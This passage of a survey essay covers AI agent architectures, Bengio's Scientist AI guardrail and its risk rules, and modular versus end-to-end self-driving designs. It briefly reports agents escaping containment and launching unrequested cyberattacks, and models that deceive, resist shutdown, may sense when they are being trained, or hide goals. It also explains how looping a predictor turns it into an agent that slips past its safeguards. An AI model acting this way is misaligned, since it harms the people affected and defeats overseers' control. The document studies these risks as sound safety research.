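The first code describes ancestry. A match could have a documented origin in the older architecture, a similar structure, a similar function with a different internal design, or only similar connections between parts. The second code rates how fully the modern system implements the mechanism, from 0 to 4. For a memory, a command that saves notes would be level 1 and an organised store of notes level 2. At level 3, an event such as a failed test would automatically trigger retrieval. At level 4, the results would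 change what the agent retrieves in future.

Only one of the 19 matches in Fan and Lan's detailed list has a documented origin. It links recent agents to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, in which an agent commits to a plan until it has a reason to reconsider. Thirteen matches are similar in function but different in design. Fan and Lan conclude that most of the resemblance arose independently, as engineers faced the same problems and found similar solutions. But they identify documented origins by what designers cited, so they would miss Soar's influence on an engineer who had learned about it but did not mention it.

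The implementations go deeper than the lack of documented ancestry might suggest. Nine of the ten older architectures have at least one modern match at level 3 or 4. What Fan and Lan mostly find missing are couplings, in which one mechanism's result controls another. Two of these come from architectures described earlier:

- In Soar, an impasse, the substate that resolves it and the resulting chunk form one process. Modern systems can diagnose errors, try repairs on a separate copy of their work, or learn from failures. None of those reviewed joins all these steps.
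- ACT-R couples the activation of facts with the utilities of rules. Modern agents can learn what to store and retrieve, but none of those reviewed combines activation, retrieval time and the value of the next action in one calculation.

Fan and Lan call their codes provisional because only one person assigned them and no independent rater had checked them. The list of missing couplings also depends on which systems the search found. It originally had six, but Fan and Lan removed one after finding that a system called GraSP already implemented it. They do not claim that adding the other five would improve an agent, and they propose experiments to find out.

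### What a better model could take over

Sumers and colleagues considered whether models might make the rest of the architecture unnecessary. A future model could keep its whole history in a very long context and compare actions there. A still more capable one might do all this inside its network without writing anything down. They thought either was unlikely soon, but expected longer contexts to reduce the need for separate memory. That expectation fits the argument of Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which use more computation tend to overtake designs built on human knowledge.

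Some of this has already happened. Strong models can now solve planning problems that once required a symbolic planner, and keeping the full history worked better than most managed memories in Continual Learning Bench. Developers can also train a model to do work that a harness used to do. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach agents to keep their own records in ordinary files. The model has to learn what to write down to succeed at the training tasks, which include 11,218 software repairs, some too long for a single context, and series of shopping sessions in which no transcript carries over from one session to the next.

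Even then, something outside the model has to store the files. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists saving and restoring an agent's state and recovering from errors among the unsolved problems of agent design. It warns that agents can repeat mistakes from their stored experience or get stuck in unproductive loops.

Permissions also need separate software, because an instruction in the prompt not to delete files works only if the model follows it, whereas a harness can block the command. Fan and Lan propose extending this arrangement to the whole agent, so that the model suggests actions and a separate program authorises them using a lasting record of goals, budgets and failures. The quality of these decisions would depend on the program's rules, and strict rules may block useful work.

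Recovery from a failure can depend on both the model and the harness. Suppose the coding agent's computer restarts just after it has sent a command to update the robot's delivery database. A better model may be more able to work out what to do next, but it has no record of whether the update finished. If the harness or the database recorded the result, the agent can check it before running the command again.

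## Designs that separate knowledge from action for safety

A harness can block a dangerous command only if something detects the danger, and the model best able to predict the consequences is often the one proposing the command. Some researchers would therefore divide AI systems so that the part with the most knowledge has no goals of its own. People, or a simpler program, would decide how to use that knowledge.

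### Drexler's bounded services

Many discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, assumed a single agent that pursues goals and rewrites itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could cover almost any task even if no single service could.

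Drexler argued that an AI system could have even superhuman knowledge of the world without behaving strategically. His main example was language translation. A translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Training it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge towards translating.

He also separated developing a system from using it. A development service could collect journey data from a thousand parcel robots, train a new route model, test it and send all the robots the model but not the training software. Engineers can test a stable product like this thoroughly before release, which is harder with a robot that keeps changing itself.

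Drexler's proposal allows agents, as long as they are products built for particular tasks. He acknowledged that the services could help people build more dangerous agents, and that researchers needed to study when a group of services might start to behave like an agent.

### Scientist AI: theories and probabilities

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes a more specific design for the part that holds knowledge in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. Their system, Scientist AI, would have great intelligence, no goals, and no way to act except by giving probabilities.

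Its world model generates theories about causes and effects. It gives each theory a weight that depends on how simple the theory is and how well it explains the data:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ *P*(theory) × *P*(data | theory)

An inference machine then answers questions. To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, it averages over the theories:

*P*(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(*Y* | *X*, theory)

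Scientist AI would average over many explanations, as AIXI's predictor does, but unlike AIXI it has no planner. Calculating the average exactly would take too much computation, so a neural network would approximate it. The network is meant to give calibrated probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% turn out to be true.

Scientist AI's training data would distinguish facts from claims. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, says that only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results would enter the data as facts. If a website states that a lift is safe, the data would record only that a certain source wrote this on a certain date. The system would have to infer whether the lift is safe, which would be a separate, hidden variable. An ordinary language model, by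 contrast, learns to continue the website's text whether or not the writer was honest.

Scientist AI could also help with research without carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator to suggest experiments, which people would then perform. If two theories were equally likely, for example, the generator would suggest an experiment for which they predict different results, because the outcome would settle the question.

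### Judging another agent's action

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that checks another system's actions before they take effect. It would estimate the chance that an action breaks at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that chance is above a threshold.

Suppose a coding agent proposes installing a software patch that makes parcel robots faster, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of injuring someone is above 1%. The guardrail averages the estimates from two theories. Under the first, which has a weight of 97%, the patch works properly and the chance of an injury is 0.1%. Under the second, which has a weight of 3%, the patch delays braking and the chance is 40%. The weighted average is 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 40%, or about 1.3%, so the guardrail blocks the patch. A guardrail that used only the more likely theory would have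 allowed it.

The agent then runs a braking test that a good patch would always pass and a faulty patch would pass only one time in ten. If the patch passes, the weight of the second theory drops to about 0.3% and the average risk to 0.2%, so the guardrail allows the patch.

However, an average can hide a serious risk. If the second theory is true, the chance of injury is 40%, no matter how little weight the guardrail gives that theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more cautious rule. It multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's estimate of the risk.

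| Evidence | Weight of the faulty-braking theory | Average risk | Risk under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 3% | 1.3% | 40% |
| One test passed | 0.31% | 0.22% | 40% |
| Two independent tests passed | 0.03% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The cautious rule blocks the patch until it has passed twice. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from the same source, the rule's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. They assume that the true theory is among those considered, and they don't show how many observations are enough.

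A later version of the design also checks the system's own answers for potential harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also predicts a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer.

LawZero gives no threshold for this example, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the exact rule. The system withholds an answer if

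ln[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] − ln[ *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀) ] ≥ α

Here *p* is the chance of harm if the system gives the answer, *p*₀ is the chance if it doesn't, and α is the threshold. If *p*₀ is 1% and α is 0.5, the left side for the toxin question is −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75, far above the threshold. The system would answer only if *p* were below about 1.6%.

Small risks can add up over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but it has to assume that a perfectly honest predictor would stay within it.

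The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. This may not hold for an agent, since blocking a robot's command to brake could cause an accident. Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for agents needs a safe action to fall back on.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that it had about 40 staff by July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, but it had not decided what its eventual product would be.

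The design is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 safety argument lists requirements for converting text into facts and claims but does not give a complete algorithm. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page still listed no trained Scientist AI.

Researchers tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by disturbing a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asking it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance, called dropout, is also a training technique, so the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. This matters for safety because such a model might behave differently during training. The experiments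 did not test Scientist AI's design.

### Byrnes's Learning and Steering Subsystems

In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. Genes largely fix the Steering Subsystem, which supplies rewards, such as those for eating when hungry.

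In this account, the learned part models the world and makes plans. A hungry person's cortex stores the location of the bakery and plans the walk there, while the Steering Subsystem makes eating rewarding. This separates the source of the goals from the machinery that pursues them. In Scientist AI, by contrast, the part that models the world isn't supposed to pursue any goals.

LeCun's fixed cost module has a similar role to the Steering Subsystem, and a similar weakness. The Steering Subsystem is too simple to interpret a plan to renew an insurance policy, so it relies on learned predictions of whether the plan will turn out well. Keeping the source of reward fixed therefore doesn't determine the agent's eventual goals. Byrnes presents his account as a theory of how the brain works and a way to study the risks of building AI like it, and doesn't claim that the division makes an AI safe.

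### Asking a predictor what to do

A system that only answers questions can still become part of an agent. A user could ask Scientist AI what an expert delivery robot would do next, have a real robot do it, add the result to the question and ask again. Repeating these steps would make the combined system pursue a goal, even though Scientist AI would only be making predictions.

Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and making the system forget everything between questions. They add that technical measures need support from laws and treaties. Forgetting is a weak defence against a determined user, because a program outside the system can store what the system forgets, as a language agent's harness does.

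The objection has strong experimental support, since developers have already turned text predictors into working agents by putting them in loops. The reply has had no comparable test. The 2026 safety argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

Such checks also have a theoretical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. That agent runs the program on itself, then does something unsafe if it is labeled safe and something safe if it is labeled unsafe.

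The proof shows that no guardrail can judge every possible agent correctly, but an imperfect one can still be useful. If it wrongly labels the agent in the proof unsafe and blocks it, some useful work is lost but nobody is harmed. The proof also requires that the agent be able to run the guardrail's program or predict its verdict, which fits the 2025 paper's requirement that a guardrail be at least as capable as the system it checks.

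### Whether agents will displace tools

Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice. An agent can act without waiting for a person. It can also choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it may learn faster. Companies that use advisory systems would therefore lose business to companies that use agents, even if the advisory systems are safer.

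Drexler replied that services could provide the same value. He argued that anyone able to build a self-improving general agent could more easily build a service that develops other services, so there would be little reason to build the agent. This reply works best for tasks with a clear end, such as designing an engine. It is weaker when someone wants an AI to make as much money as possible with almost no supervision, because that person wants the AI to keep choosing its own tasks.

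Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may build powerful agents anyway, which is one reason they want Scientist AI to work as a guardrail. The guardrail would add delay and computation to every action it checked, and a company under pressure might be tempted to remove it. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that Scientist AI would also need independent verification and operational controls around it.

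Companies have moved towards agents, as Branwen expected. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that some of those agents have escaped containment and launched cyberattacks that nobody asked for. But a coding agent that fixes one bug and stops is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, so the popularity of agents doesn't settle his argument with Branwen. A fairer test would give a general agent and a set of services the same long project and computing budget, then compare their results and harmful actions.

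### Goals from training for accuracy

Training a system to be accurate could give it a reason to influence the world. LawZero's example is a Brazil player at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts might similarly learn to make the world more predictable.

One safeguard is to train a predictive system only on a fixed set of past data. Predictions made after release cannot affect the system's training score, so training never rewards it for influencing events. Developers would also have to avoid choosing between versions based on what happened after release. They could still add later observations to the training data for a future version.

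Some predictions affect events even if the system making them has no goals. Announcing a 90% chance that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and make that forecast correct, while announcing a 2% chance may keep them calm and make that forecast correct instead. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which forecast to announce. Bengio and colleagues propose that the surrounding program choose by an explicit rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

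A harder problem is that training might produce hidden goals by accident. The 2025 paper argues that hidden goals make a theory longer, which lowers its initial weight, just as longer programs get less weight in AIXI. Ten extra bits would divide that weight by 1,024. But this argument is about theories in an ideal calculation, and the network that approximates the calculation could develop its own goals.

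The 2026 paper addresses the network directly with a bound:

*P*(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by accuracy, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

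Nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The argument for *C* is weaker. If planning inside the network improves its predictions, training will favour networks that plan, and those networks may be dangerous more often than others with the same accuracy. *C* covers this possibility, but nothing in the theorem implies that *C* is small.

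The paper also concedes that a network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in words. Its explanations could then look honest while something else determined its answers. To guard against this, the paper proposes making the stated reasons contribute to each prediction and penalising explanations that don't fit together. This would make deception harder but would not rule it out.

Experiments provide stronger evidence for the problem these designs address than for the designs themselves. Researchers have documented deception and resistance to shutdown in existing models. LawZero also cites an Anthropic finding that training on text about bad behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way. These models learned by imitating people, and often from rewards as well, so their behaviour does not show what training for accuracy alone would produce. Researchers could test this directly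 by training two predictors on the same material, separating facts from claims for only one, and then checking whether either becomes less accurate when a false answer would help it influence events.

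## The general arguments for and against modular designs

Scientist AI separates knowledge from action for safety, but engineers also have practical reasons to build systems from modules. Teams can build the parts at the same time, test each one alone and replace one without changing the others. When something goes wrong, they can inspect the signals between the parts. For example, the parcel robot's owner could install a better route planner and keep the old camera software.

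### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defended building from parts with a story about two watchmakers in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If the phone interrupts him, he loses only the unit he is working on.

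Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus completes a 1,000-part watch without interruption about 4 times in 100,000, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Hora completes a ten-part unit without interruption about 9 times in 10, and needs 111 of these units for a watch.

Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, corrects this. If *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) is the average number of tries it takes to add one part, the average number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts is

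steps(*k*) = *T* × ( *T*^*k* − 1 ) / ( *T* − 1 )

Simon had used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per completed unit. The corrected calculation gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, so Tempus still needs about 1,973 times as many.

Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Testing modules separately has a similar benefit, since an engineer can get the camera software right before starting on the planner.

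Neither example fits a neural network well. Developers can save a half-trained network, so they lose little progress if training stops. The gradient also shows which way to move every weight to reduce the final error, so training isn't a blind search. Simon's argument is therefore strongest for systems that people assemble by hand.

### Are agents nearly decomposable?

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, it depends on them only through some aggregate of their behavior, such as an average.

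His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely between cubicles and between rooms. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is equally warm. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

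Layered robots come close to this. A controller can keep the parcel robot in the middle of a corridor for several seconds without new instructions, and the only feedback the planner needs is whether the robot got through the door.

Learning and decision-making fit the definition less well. During one delivery the robot's world model hardly changes, so the planner can treat it as fixed. Over several weeks, however, the planner's choices determine what data the learning component receives. If the robot never takes the lift, its model of the lift never improves. An aggregate may also contain too little information, as in the earlier choice between a safe and an unknown option, where the average payoff was not enough to tell whether the unknown option was worth trying. The separation theorem describes a special case in which a simple summary is enough.

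Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, calls this "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the parts can have effects that are hard to predict.

### Does general intelligence require separate parts?

Some recent papers argue that modules are necessary as well as useful. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) starts from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Neural networks do not guarantee this, and Eponon and colleagues regard step-by-step prompting and similar remedies as patches. They propose a framework, ReSynth, that separates reasoning, memory and identity (the agent's purpose) so that systematic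 behaviour would follow from the design.

Their argument draws on Kenneth Aizawa, whose reasoning also counts against modular designs. Aizawa describes a machine that builds sentences from separate words but is programmed so that it can write "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Building thoughts from parts therefore does not guarantee systematicity. Giving reasoning its own module doesn't guarantee it either, because the module could have the same gap. Any guarantee would have to come from the rules inside the module.

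Eponon and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models specialised in mathematics failed to chain two elementary problems together. These failures show a weakness in the models tested, but they don't show that every network trained as a whole must share it. In the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the problems with disguised names, which required it to combine actions in new ways.

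Their evidence about forgetting is more persuasive. They report one study in which modular networks were less prone to catastrophic forgetting, and another in which modular networks beat undivided ones of equal capacity at continual learning. These results make modules a promising way to learn without forgetting, but don't show that they are the only way.

De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective*, also call modularity a necessary condition for general intelligence. This is a starting assumption of their mathematical framework, not a result.

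### Errors and lost information at the boundaries

Mistakes can accumulate as information passes through a series of modules. If four independent stages are each right 95% of the time, all four are right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently and that no stage corrects another. If half of each stage's errors are caught and corrected, the figure rises to about 90%. If all four stages fail only on the same foggy mornings, it is 95%. The calculation also doesn't estimate how often a single network would be wrong on the same task.

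An interface can also discard information that a later module needs. In early self-driving systems, a programmer might have represented a nearby vehicle by its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the driver was waving another car through, the planner would not receive that information. Dmitri Dolgov, co-CEO of the robotaxi company Waymo, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

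Yet passing on less information sometimes helps. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that compressing a driving network's perceptual output before passing it to the planner made driving in simulation substantially more robust. A planner that receives every detail may learn to rely on irrelevant ones.

Designers may also put the boundaries in the wrong places. Saltzer points out that the right division can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible ones, and that a poor division may rule out a function the system needs.

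### "The Bitter Lesson" and "A Better Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers keep overestimating the value of their own designs. They build in what they know about a task, which helps at first but later holds back progress. A general method that can use much more computing power then overtakes their designs. Sutton identifies two such methods, search and learning.

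His examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search and self-play succeeded about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Tesauro's hand-designed features made TD-Gammon stronger at backgammon, which fits the early part of the pattern.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" counts against built-in knowledge more than against modules. AlphaZero combines a search program with a neural network, and both benefit from more computing power. Sutton's own OaK architecture has several fixed components. But his argument does count against hand-written interfaces between modules, because they fix in advance what information one module can pass to another.

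Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots described earlier, replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that learning still requires human design, but in a different place. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because engineers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network's structure and label its training images. Brooks would count all this effort, along with the computing and energy, among the resources a method requires.

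Brooks is right that general methods contain human design, but some designs are much more reusable than others. The assumption about position works for cats, road signs and tumours, whereas a rule for recognising stop signs has only that use. Brooks also expected rising costs and slower improvements in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical. Companies have since trained far larger networks, but his comparison of power use remains relevant to small robots. He noted that a self-driving car's computers use 2,500 watts, while the brain uses 20.

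It can be hard to tell in advance whether the lesson counts for or against a method. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that language models use massive computation but also contain much human knowledge. He expects agents that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel suggests that such an agent could start from a language model. Sutton replies that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice.

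### Three ways to build a self-driving car

Self-driving is the fullest practical test of these arguments, because developers have tried every main design on the same task. Suppose a van has stopped halfway into the lane. In a traditional pipeline:

1. Perception reports an object of a certain size, 20 metres ahead and not moving.
2. Prediction estimates where the van and other road users will be over the next few seconds.
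3. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid them.
4. Control turns the steering wheel and applies the brakes.

At the other extreme, a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, and nothing inside it has to represent the van explicitly.

UniAD, introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), lies between these designs. It has separate modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning. The modules exchange learned lists of numbers, so training can determine what each list contains. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's slides of the same title, the developers trained perception first, then perception, prediction and planning together. Tracking and mapping both improved the motion forecasts.

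UniAD shows why the term "end-to-end" causes confusion. According to *Planning-oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), systems like UniAD keep their internal structure and are end-to-end because training organises the parts around the final driving behaviour. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places UniAD close to its hybrid category for the same reason.

### Controlled comparisons

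Much of the early evidence came from open-loop tests, in which a program proposes a path for a recorded drive and researchers measure how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The program's choices never affect what happens next. In such a test, *PARA-Drive* (2024) reports up to 43.3% fewer collisions than earlier systems after running similar modules in parallel instead of in sequence.

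Open-loop scores are a poor way to rank designs, however. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) describes a simple network that matched leading systems on these scores using only the car's own motion, and nothing about the road or other vehicles. A car going straight at a steady speed usually continues to do so, but a program that relies on this will hit the stopped van.

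*UniTeD* (2026) compares learning perception and planning separately with learning them jointly in one system. Joint learning raised the system's driving score by 2.8 points, which the paper attributes to less information loss and fewer accumulated errors.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, kept UniAD's trained perception and forecasts fixed and replaced only its learned planner, using 16 hand-written planners in turn. The test covered 436 scenarios in a realistic simulator and was closed-loop, so each decision affected what the car met next. Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best planner searched for a path the car could physically drive and then optimised the car's movement over the next three seconds. It scored 41.8 out of 100, against 32.0 for UniAD.

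| Other cars added to the scene | UniAD's planner | Best hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

The hand-written planner did no better against cars that steered at it, because a planner can only avoid dangers that appear in the earlier modules' output, and UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn.

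The experiment also shows how modules help diagnose failures. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look could attribute those collisions to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could have been either perception or planning.

Some of the improvement may come from the simulator's scoring, which does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On a benchmark that does penalise it, the same planner did worse than a simpler one that followed the mapped route. Look also tested only one end-to-end model, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

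These results are compatible. *UniTeD* shows that training a learned planner together with perception helps. *Look* shows that a hand-written planner can still make better use of jointly trained perception than the planner trained with it.

### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve describe

Commercial designs have moved towards large learned components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three of them. A fast encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

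Waymo trains its network end to end. The components exchange learned lists of numbers, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads that engineers and other programs can check. A separate validation layer examines each proposed path before the car follows it. The system learns away from the road. Waymo finds examples of poor driving, retrains the system and tests it in simulation before updating the cars.

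Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that the self-driving industry's many small, specialised modules became impossible to maintain. It now prefers a few large models but rejects a single network that nobody can inspect.

Tesla and Wayve emphasise the simplicity of using one network. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had used modules because they were easier to debug, but had found human values hard to write as code. Wayve trains a single model for the whole driving task and argues that this model adapts more easily to new cities. But Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", so its design may be less uniform than its description suggests.

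Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, not how many parts it has. All three companies use end-to-end training, so they mainly disagree about how many components to keep and how much to check separately.

### Why safety records don't settle the question

Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. This is evidence for the safety of the whole service, but it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, whereas Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla's system as camera-only. The companies also drive on different roads, and quiet, well-mapped streets have fewer hazards than unfamiliar roads in bad weather.

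Human supervision can distort the comparison even more. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles, but a supervising driver prevents 19 out of 20 crashes. The supervised car will crash once every 2 million miles. A driverless system that makes such an error every million miles, with nobody to intervene, will crash twice as often, even though its software is ten times more reliable.

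A fair test would give different architectures the same sensors, maps, roads and level of supervision. Waymo has come closest to describing such a test. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard. He gave no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in standards that favour its approach.

### Specialised parts inside a single network

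If training creates specialised parts by itself, the choice between building modules and training one network matters less. A language model can plan without a built-in planner, but this doesn't show that training has created a specialised part for planning, because the model may plan with the same weights it uses for everything else. To show that such a part exists, researchers would have to disable one group of units and find that planning is damaged while other abilities stay mostly intact.

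There is good evidence that training can specialise parts that designers have already defined. In H-JEPA, for example, the upper levels kept the simulated robot's position and lost most of the information about its legs. Zhang and colleagues had set the number of levels and their time steps, but training determined what each level represented. Waymo's designers built the fast encoder to divide a scene into objects, and training determines which details it records about each object.

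There is weaker evidence that useful boundaries appear without such help. Catastrophic forgetting suggests that ordinary training does not reliably keep skills apart, but it isn't conclusive, because training could also overwrite a well-separated part. None of the driving comparisons above tested whether a single network had formed its own perception and planning modules.

### Different standards of success

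Researchers also disagree because they want different things from an architecture. Psychologists who use ACT-R want it to behave like a person, mistakes included. They would count an ACT-R model that reproduces the delay in the fan effect as a success, but an engineer building a search tool would treat the same delay as a fault.

The chess researchers in Sutton's essay had a similar disagreement with the builders of the program that beat the world champion, objecting that its search "was not how people played chess". The objection mattered if the aim was to explain human thought, but not if it was to win. Sutton told Patel that researchers in reinforcement learning and in language models can also lose the ability to talk to each other.

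Safety engineers may accept a lower score for a system they can inspect. A network that drives slightly better on average could still be harder to approve if nobody can tell why it crashed. Look's result would interest an engineer even if the two planners had scored the same, because swapping them identified the cause of 31 crashes.

In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), de los Riscos and colleagues propose a common mathematical language for comparing architectures. It would describe the connections between an agent's modules separately from the knowledge the modules use, and list properties such as how much experience the agent needs and how stable its learning is. Using it could show that two groups are describing the same design in different terms, but they would still have to decide whether speed, resemblance to people or ease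 of inspection matters most for the job.
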